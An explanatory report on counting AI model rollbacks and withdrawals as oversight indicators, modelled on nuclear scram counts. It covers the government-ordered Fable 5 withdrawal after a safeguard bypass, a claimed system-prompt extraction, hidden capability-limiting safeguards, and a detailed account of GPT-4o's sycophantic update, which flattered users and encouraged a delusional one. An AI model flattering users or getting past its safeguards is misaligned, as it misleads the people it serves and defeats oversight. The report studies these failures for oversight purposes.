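# Model rollbacks and post-release withdrawals as risk indicators for frontier AI developers

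## What a model rollback is and what a risk indicator is for

A model rollback replaces a released AI model, or an update to one, with an earlier version. Developers can also undo a release by pausing one feature while the rest of the product keeps running, as Google did in 2024 with its Gemini chatbot's images of people, or by withdrawing a whole model, temporarily or permanently. A withdrawal that a government requires is an ordered withdrawal. All of these acts are called reversals. A mitigation is a quick, partial fix, such as an extra filter, that leaves the model in place and so is not a reversal.

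People who oversee frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are interested in rollbacks and withdrawals because outsiders can often see them. Millions of users may notice a rollback, while test results and internal objections mostly stay inside the company. Whether these events are also informative depends on how developers assemble and release a chatbot, and on how useful a count of unwelcome events is to overseers in any industry.

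### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot runs on a trained model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. They train a base model on a large amount of text and tune it on examples of good answers. Then they have the model produce its own answers, score these with reward signals, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

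Users never interact with a model's weights alone. Before each conversation, the developer inserts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about tone, length and forbidden topics that the user does not normally see. Filters, which are often smaller models, check requests and answers and block some of them. Ordinary software stores the conversation, connects the model to tools such as web search, and fixes default settings, including how long the model reasons before it answers.

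A fault can enter at any of these layers, and to a user a software fault can look like a worse model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the quality of its work had dropped. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes outside the weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to shorten waiting times, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. It restored the old setting on 7 April. A change to the caching software on 26 March was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an idle period, but a bug cleared it at every turn until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words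 and the text between tool calls to 25. According to InfoQ (2026), this line had passed weeks of internal testing. Broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% loss of quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The faults were hard to find because each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic wrote in its engineering account that neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problem at first. Customers who used the same models through the API, without Claude Code, were unaffected, which is good evidence that the faults were in the layers around the models.

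A shipped defect is a serious fault that gets through the developer's checks and reaches users. Exposure time is the time from a defect's release until users are no longer exposed to it, which was about 34, 15 and 4 days for the three Claude Code changes. People could disagree about whether a 3% loss of coding quality is serious enough to be a shipped defect, so anyone counting shipped defects has to decide this beforehand.

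### From candidate to full release

A release usually goes through the same stages whichever layer changes, though a small prompt edit may skip several of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes nearly the same order for ChatGPT updates.

The developer starts with a candidate, a version it thinks may be better than the current one. Staff run it through offline evaluations, which are fixed collections of questions and tasks with a scoring method. These are easy to repeat and compare across versions, but they detect only the kinds of fault that somebody has written a test for. Experienced staff then spend time talking to the candidate. They can notice that something is off without having a number for it, which helps them detect problems but weakens their case in any later argument about whether to launch.

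Safety tests come next. The developer checks whether the candidate helps people who want to do harm, and how it answers someone who writes about suicide or an illness. For the most capable models, the developer also tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and uses red teams, which are people who try to make the model misbehave. A bad result on these tests can stop a launch.

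If the candidate passes, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. It compares the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use. The developer then releases the new version to all users over hours or days. After the full rollout, staff monitor complaints and usage data for faults that did not appear in the earlier stages.

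Pre-release assurance covers the tests, reviews and decisions meant to show that a model or update is fit for release. A/B testing is a borderline case because some real users are already using the candidate.

Developers do not expect any one of these stages to catch everything. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. In the tests that the update summarises, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. On this view, a reversal is the last layer of defence, and its use means that the earlier layers missed a problem.

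### What it takes to reverse

Most leading chatbots are hosted models, which means the weights stay on servers the developer controls and users send requests to them over the internet. The developer reverses a release by changing what those servers run. If it has kept the earlier version, it can direct traffic back to that version, and users don't have to do anything. Changing a line in a system prompt is even quicker, because the prompt is only text.

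Even so, a full rollback takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, because a faster switch might have introduced new faults. A rollback also removes good changes along with bad ones, since an update tends to combine many separate adjustments in one new model. A developer that prefers mitigation to a rollback is therefore not necessarily being evasive.

Rollbacks and withdrawals don't work once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep running it, share it, and train it further in ways that remove its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot reach the existing copies. This limitation applies to models near the frontier, since the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.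 A company that publishes weights may have hardly any reversals on record because it cannot reverse a release, in which case its short record would not be evidence of careful checking.

### Counting reactor shutdowns

A risk indicator is a regularly reported number that an overseer uses to decide where to look more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a set of them since 2000, when it replaced a system of plant assessments that had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective. One of the NRC's indicators counts scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns.

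A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, typically by inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction. Either equipment (an automatic scram) or an operator (a manual scram) can trigger it. Like a rollback, a scram shows both that something disturbed normal operation and that the protective action worked. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff said they relied on scram data because events that disturb a plant can test its safety systems and operators, and because the data leave little room for interpretation.

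That objectivity took some drafting. Plants report under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the industry's trade association publishes and produces jointly with the NRC. It defines an unplanned scram as one that was not an intentional part of a test or a planned operation. Scrams from equipment failure, human error or a spurious signal all count. A shutdown ahead of an approaching tornado does not, and neither does a manual scram at low power that completes a normal planned shutdown. Only scrams from a critical reactor, meaning one with a self-sustaining chain reaction, enter the calculation:

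indicator value = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ hours of critical operation in the last four quarters) × 7,000

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at about 80% availability, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a typical year. A reactor with 2 scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a value of 2 ÷ 8,000 × 7,000 = 1.75. Dividing by hours makes a reactor that ran all year comparable with one that spent months under repair, but it gives a single scram too much weight when the hours are few. One scram in 2,000 hours would give 3.5, double the value of the reactor that had two. The guideline therefore doesn't require a value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, although the plant still reports the raw figures.

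The NRC compares each value with three thresholds. A threshold is the value at which the overseer does something more than routine.

| Band | Indicator value | Scrams in 8,000 critical hours | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | Routine inspection only |
| White | above 3.0 | 4 to 6 | The plant analyses the causes; inspectors review its analysis |
| Yellow | above 6.0 | 7 to 28 | Inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends |
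| Red | above 25.0 | 29 or more | Broad inspection, including the plant's safety culture; its managers are expected to meet the commissioners |

These values are current. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* notes that a new revision of the guideline has applied to data since January 2025, but the same three numbers appear in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), which took effect on the same date, and on the agency's public display page, *Quarterly Performance Indicators*. NRC staff planned to review individual indicators case by case from January 2026. The industry's proposal, in Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026) for the Nuclear Energy Institute, would drop the separate indicator for scrams with complications and rely on the general scram count instead.

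The lowest threshold is based on plants' past records, and the upper two are based on estimates of risk. To set the lowest, the NRC took the highest value that each plant had recorded and chose a round number that left about 95% of plants in the green band. A plant that crosses it is unusual, but a few plants will be unusual in any population, partly by chance. For the upper two, analysts used models of particular plants to find the scram rates at which the expected frequency of reactor core damage would rise by 1 in 100,000 per year (yellow) and 1 in 10,000 per year (red). According to the NRC, even a plant in the red band still has some margin before it poses an undue risk to the public.

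So a white indicator does not prove a fault. The basis document calls the measure "only an indicator of performance rather than a criterion for regulatory action". In practice, though, the response is almost automatic, because a single white value is enough to bring a supplemental inspection under the assessment manual that the NRC (2026) issued in May. Inspectors then look for a fault. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) directs them to check whether the plant has established how long the problem existed, who found it, what chances there were to find it earlier, and whether the same cause could affect other equipment. It also warns that, because the indicators are generic, an assessment of the particular plant may better describe how much a white value matters.

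Before the system began, the NRC tested its proposed indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already graded. As a set, the indicators could generally separate poor performers from superior ones, but they did less well with average ones. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgements more closely than scrams did. The managers had graded some plants poorly because of design problems that no indicator measured. For this reason, the NRC has always used the indicators alongside inspections.

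A low count can also lead to less scrutiny, so a plant's managers have reasons of their own to want one. Since 2020 American reactors have had roughly half as many scrams a year as in the first five years of the system. NRC staff cited this, along with other trends, when they proposed changes that would bring total cuts in direct inspection hours to 38%. The commissioners approved the revised programme in March 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

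The NRC partly foresaw this difficulty and looked for indicators that would encourage appropriate action by both the plants and its own inspectors. But the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) records that in the first year some industry representatives objected that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down.

An overseer who counts AI developers' rollbacks and withdrawals faces two problems. A reversal may reflect poor checking before release, a sound response afterwards, or both, and the count alone can't show which. Developers who know their reversals are being counted may also become slower to make them.

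## Deciding which reversals to count

Two people who read the same reports about a withdrawn model should record it the same way. Otherwise, a rise in the count may reflect only a change in who is counting. The scram definition explicitly covers awkward cases, such as the approaching tornado. Reversals have more of these cases, because a developer can undo part of a release, undo it only for some users, or undo it because a government insists.

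### Classifying an event

The coder, the person who keeps the record, can first decide whether an event is a reversal by comparing what users had before it with what they have afterwards. In a reversal, people outside the company were using something the developer had released, and they lose it or go back to an earlier version without the developer having planned this. If users move to a newer model, the event is a retirement of the old one, and if they keep the same version with something added, it is a mitigation.

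The same comparison can classify most changes to system prompts. Deleting a recently added line is a rollback of an update because it returns users to an earlier version, while writing a new line to suppress a fault is a mitigation. Of the three Claude Code repairs in April 2026, the restored reasoning setting and the deleted word limit were rollbacks, and the fix to the caching software was a mitigation. An A/B test that ends without a launch is neither, because the developer was still deciding whether to release the candidate.

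Four questions then describe the event:

| Question | Possible entries | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of act was it? | Mitigation, pause, rollback, withdrawal | Enter the most far-reaching act and list any earlier steps under the same event |
| Who decided? | Developer, platform, government | Enter "government" if an agency with power over the developer ordered the act or asked for it beforehand |
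| Why? | Safety, accuracy, law, cost, user demand | Enter the reason that the decision-maker gave first, and note any other reason that critics allege |
| Does it reach every user? | Yes, no | Enter "no" if anyone outside the developer's control holds a copy of the weights |

A platform is a company that distributes a model somebody else made, such as a cloud service. Safety and accuracy can overlap as reasons, because a false answer can also hurt someone. One way to separate them is to ask whether a correct answer would have removed the problem. If so, the reason is accuracy. "Law" applies when a developer acts to meet a legal duty. It doesn't cover every government action, because a government usually has its own reason for acting. One decision counts as one event, however many models it removes.

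### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

European law has terms for undoing a release, but they suit physical goods better than chatbots. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from deployers or stop them from using it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The difference is clear for a faulty toaster, because the manufacturer withdraws the ones in shops and recalls the ones in people's kitchens.

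When a developer shuts down a hosted model, it cuts off new and existing customers at the same time, so the shutdown is both a withdrawal and a recall. Customers have nothing to return, because the weights never left the provider. Most people would call this a withdrawal, but it is closer to what the EU AI Act calls a recall, so anyone comparing a count of reversals with European records will have to adjust for the difference in terms.

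The Act also has no term for a rollback, in which the service keeps running on an earlier version. Its definition of recall doesn't require a fault, so read literally, it covers the ordinary retirement of an old system. A "deployer" is someone who uses a system for more than personal, non-professional purposes, so a strict reader could argue that a product with only private users has no deployers and can't be recalled in the Act's sense. This matters little in practice, since most chatbots also have business customers.

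Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, not its result. A developer that takes down a download page has made a withdrawal in the Act's sense even if thousands of people keep their copies. The coder therefore needs to record separately whether a reversal reaches every user.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "withdraw or recall the model", but Article 3 defines those terms only for AI systems, which are built on models. If the Commission requested the recall of a model that hundreds of other companies had built into their products, the definitions would not settle whether those products also had to stop working.

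### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the hardest case for any classification, because a government ordered it and disagrees with the company about how serious the underlying fault was.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company described as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, filters that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately set the classifiers to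 catch some harmless requests too.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

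Lutnick used export controls and did not order Anthropic to switch the models off. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

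#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller explanation on social media the day after the order, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and according to Sacks, Amodei refused. Sacks added that the government had acted reluctantly and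 wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios much the same, and accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. This person said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the fault or paused access. An administration official said no other developer received such a letter because, in the government's view, no other model had reached the level that Mythos set. Semafor also reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

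#### Anthropic's objection and the critics

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results without a bypass. The company disagreed that such a finding should be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It wrote that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had publicly called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's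 Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Several security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 50 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. They argued that rival models had similar abilities and that the order took a useful tool away from people who find and fix software flaws. One signatory, Joshua Saxe, accepted that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs, but called it an incremental advance on models that anyone could already use.

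Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that the developer has released the technology to that user. The essay adds that the government would probably reply that foreign companies can collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them, so access alone may be enough to transfer some of its abilities. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

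Others suspected a political motive. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thought the order singled out a company already out of favour. Sacks denied any connection.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions that an overseer would also want answered. They asked whether other public models have the same capability and whether the department had tested those models to the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order.

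#### The return of access

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. The group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide from 1 July.

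Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. In classification terms, this was an ordered withdrawal that the company ended with a mitigation.

The settlement also had conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement but gave no criteria for doing so.

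### What the order says about Anthropic's checks

There is only thin evidence that Anthropic's pre-release assurance failed badly, though an overseer who saw only "withdrawn after three days" might conclude that it had.

Anthropic had tested the safeguards at length. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. One outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, which Anthropic disclosed at launch. Anthropic also wrote that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks.

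The discovery of a narrow bypass within days was roughly what Anthropic had predicted. Its classifiers are set to block dangerous requests and also a margin of probably harmless ones, so that a small failure lets through only requests in that margin. According to Anthropic, the bypass let through one kind of behaviour from this margin and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Even by this account, the classifiers missed something they were supposed to block, and an outside team found the gap before Anthropic did.

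Sacks described a much worse failure, in which the bypass gave access to the abilities the safeguards were meant to contain. If he was right, Fable 5 shipped with a defect that had an exposure time of a little over three days. Anthropic's description seems better supported. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and Moussouris, who had read the report, agreed with its description, whereas the government published no evidence. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its agreement carries some weight, though only Anthropic has reported it.

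The government's part in the checks is similarly disputed. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. Axios's source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. If either account is true, the government's own check also failed to stop a release that the government undid three days later.

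The order is better evidence of how Anthropic responded after release, but here too the accounts conflict. Either the company refused a reasonable request to fix a fault, or it received 90 minutes' notice of a threat that nobody would describe. Developers and governments also had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much ability a technique unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could find it. If a neutral party had scored the jailbreak this way, an overseer could have judged the fault itself. As it is, the withdrawal is mainly evidence of what the government was willing to do.

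For this reason, ordered withdrawals should have their own record, outside the main count. An overseer who includes them in the main count is partly counting the government's decisions and presenting them as facts about the developer. The separate record should also include withdrawals that an agency only requested. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to the 1 p.m. demand and taken Fable 5 down before any letter arrived. If the separate record covered only formal orders, that decision would have added a withdrawal to Anthropic's main count, while waiting for the letter added nothing to it.

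### Smaller boundary cases

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 and deleted them within hours. In a post of 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", namely toxicity testing. This case belongs in the count because the developer withdrew the model for safety reasons. Nobody had shown that the model produced toxic text, so the withdrawal is not evidence of a defect in the released model. It is still much clearer evidence about pre-release assurance than the Fable 5 case, because the developer admitted that it had missed a required test.

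Microsoft's withdrawal did not remove every copy of the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the files and reposted them on public sites. If the missing test had later revealed a serious fault, users' exposure to it would have continued indefinitely.

Google's removal of its Gemma model from AI Studio is harder to classify. Gemma had produced false allegations of sexual misconduct against Senator Marsha Blackburn, who complained to the company. In a post on 1 November 2025, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said that AI Studio was a tool for developers and that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. Google kept Gemma available through the API. Developers also had the weights and had built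 them into hundreds of applications, as Blackburn stressed in a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025).

People who used Gemma in AI Studio lost access without notice, so the event counts as a withdrawal, but only from that product. The decision was Google's, since a single senator's complaint is not a request from an agency with power over the company. The reason is accuracy, because a correct answer would have removed the problem. Existing databases don't always make these distinctions. The OECD incident monitor's entry is headlined *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), which a hurried coder could take to mean that Google had switched the model off everywhere.

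OpenAI's return of GPT-4o in August 2025 was not a rollback, because it reversed the removal of an old model rather than the release of a new one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no transition period, and many users objected. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the replies of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and announced on 12 August that it was available to all of them by default. GPT-5 stayed in place throughout.

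GPT-4o's restoration is still worth recording separately because it shows how user demand can conflict with safety. OpenAI had rolled back an update to the model in April 2025 for excessive flattery, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its people-pleasing style as part of its appeal to attached users. An overseer who treated every restored model as a sign of caution would misinterpret this case.

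OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Retirements like this are routine. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT less than a month later. Routine retirements are not counted because users move to a newer model. A developer could abuse this exclusion by rushing out a replacement for a faulty model and calling the change a retirement. If the developer or a credible outside report names a fault as the reason, the coder should record the event as a mitigation.

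Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards against helping people build competing AI models, so a user could receive deliberately weakened help without knowing it. After protests, Anthropic made these safeguards visible because of user demand and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept both the model and the safeguards in place.

### Delays before release and models kept internal

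In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Some critics doubt the company's motives for such measures.

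A delay is not a reversal, whatever the motive, because no user has lost access to the model or been exposed to its defects. Delays are also nearly impossible to count consistently, since every large project slips and outsiders rarely learn the original schedule. Counting them would make a developer that stopped to improve its safeguards look worse than one that pressed on. Staged releases are not reversals either. When OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners in June 2026, at the government's request, it held back part of a release but did not withdraw anything users already had.

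A larger gap in a count that begins at public release is that it misses models a company uses only internally. Developers use new models in their own research, and Anthropic announced a trial 14-day wait before newly trained frontier models may help to develop their successors. If staff found such a model behaving dangerously and switched it off, the event would resemble a withdrawal except that no customer would notice. The EU definitions have a similar gap, since Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

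A developer could therefore keep its count at zero by releasing less and using more internally. Overseers would then learn as little about its checks from its record as they do from the short record of a company that publishes weights. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a law and AI organisation, has called for greater visibility into internal deployments, arguing that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. Until overseers have that visibility, they can record only the internal shutdowns that developers choose to disclose. They must keep these apart from the public count, because otherwise a more open company would seem to have more shutdowns.

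| Treatment | Event | Reason for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Include | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Developer restored an earlier version |
| Include | Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Developer paused a released feature |
| Include | Claude Code reasoning setting and word limit, April 2026 | Developer restored earlier settings; reason is accuracy |
| Include | WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Developer withdrew the model; copies remain in use |
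| Include | Gemma in AI Studio, late 2025 | Developer withdrew it from one product; copies remain in use |
| Record separately | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government ordered the withdrawal; one event for both models |
| Record separately | Fable 5's invisible safeguards, June 2026; Claude Code caching fix, April 2026 | Mitigations: the model stayed in place |
| Record separately | Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Developer undid a removal and kept the new release |
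| Record separately | Shutdown of a model used only inside a company | No public release; depends on voluntary disclosure |
| Exclude | Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Users moved to newer models after notice |
| Exclude | Anthropic's postponed pretraining, November 2026 | Nobody outside the company had the model |
| Exclude | GPT-5.6's limited first release, June 2026 | Developer held back access and removed none |
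| Exclude | A/B test that ends without a launch | Developer had not yet decided to release |

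## Reconstructing a rollback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is probably the best publicly documented of the events that belong in the count. An update in late April 2025 made the model, then the default in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI restored an earlier version within a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published. That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, added much that the company had left out.

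### From rollout to restoration

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints followed almost immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

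After watching early usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it started the full rollback. Free users were back on the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that Altman expected to finish the switch for paying users later that day. By late Tuesday the older version was running for everyone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

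These dates are enough to calculate the exposure time, though only as a range, because the sources mostly give days and not hours.

| Counting from | To the system prompt change, late on 27 April | To full restoration, late on 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Start of rollout, 24 April | 3 to 4 days | 5 to 6 days |
| End of rollout, 25 April | 2 to 3 days | 4 to 5 days |

The time to record for the rollback is 5 to 6 days, though the shorter time to the first mitigation, a prompt change, is also worth recording. OpenAI said the prompt change was meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but published no measurement of how much it removed. Neither figure covers the exposure of people who received the new version in the A/B test before launch.

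Within that total, OpenAI took about two days after the full rollout to decide that there was a problem, hours to apply a partial fix, and roughly two more days to return every user to the old version. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period but not the last. OpenAI noticed the fault quickly compared with the Claude Code faults of 2026, the longest of which lasted about 34 days. But this fault was easier to notice because it reached every user at once and produced responses funny enough to screenshot.

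### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. One rollback among so few updates is weak evidence of how often rollbacks happen. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something was wrong with the answer. But people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

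An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average score.

| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
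| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a developer tested either new signal alone, the frank answer would still score higher, but by a smaller margin. With both signals in place, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards it. The real update was more complicated, because it included changes other than reward signals, and OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

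Some early explanations put more of the blame on the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had found changes in wording that could explain the flattery. The prompt may well have contributed, but if it had been the main cause, OpenAI would have had little reason to spend another day replacing the model after changing the prompt on Sunday night. The company later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

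### What each check returned

The update went through the usual stages before release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The safety tests that could block the launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

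None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of the launch process. The company had reason to anticipate the problem. It had already written in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed a test for the behaviour in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

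Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The version known inside the company as HH stood out in the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

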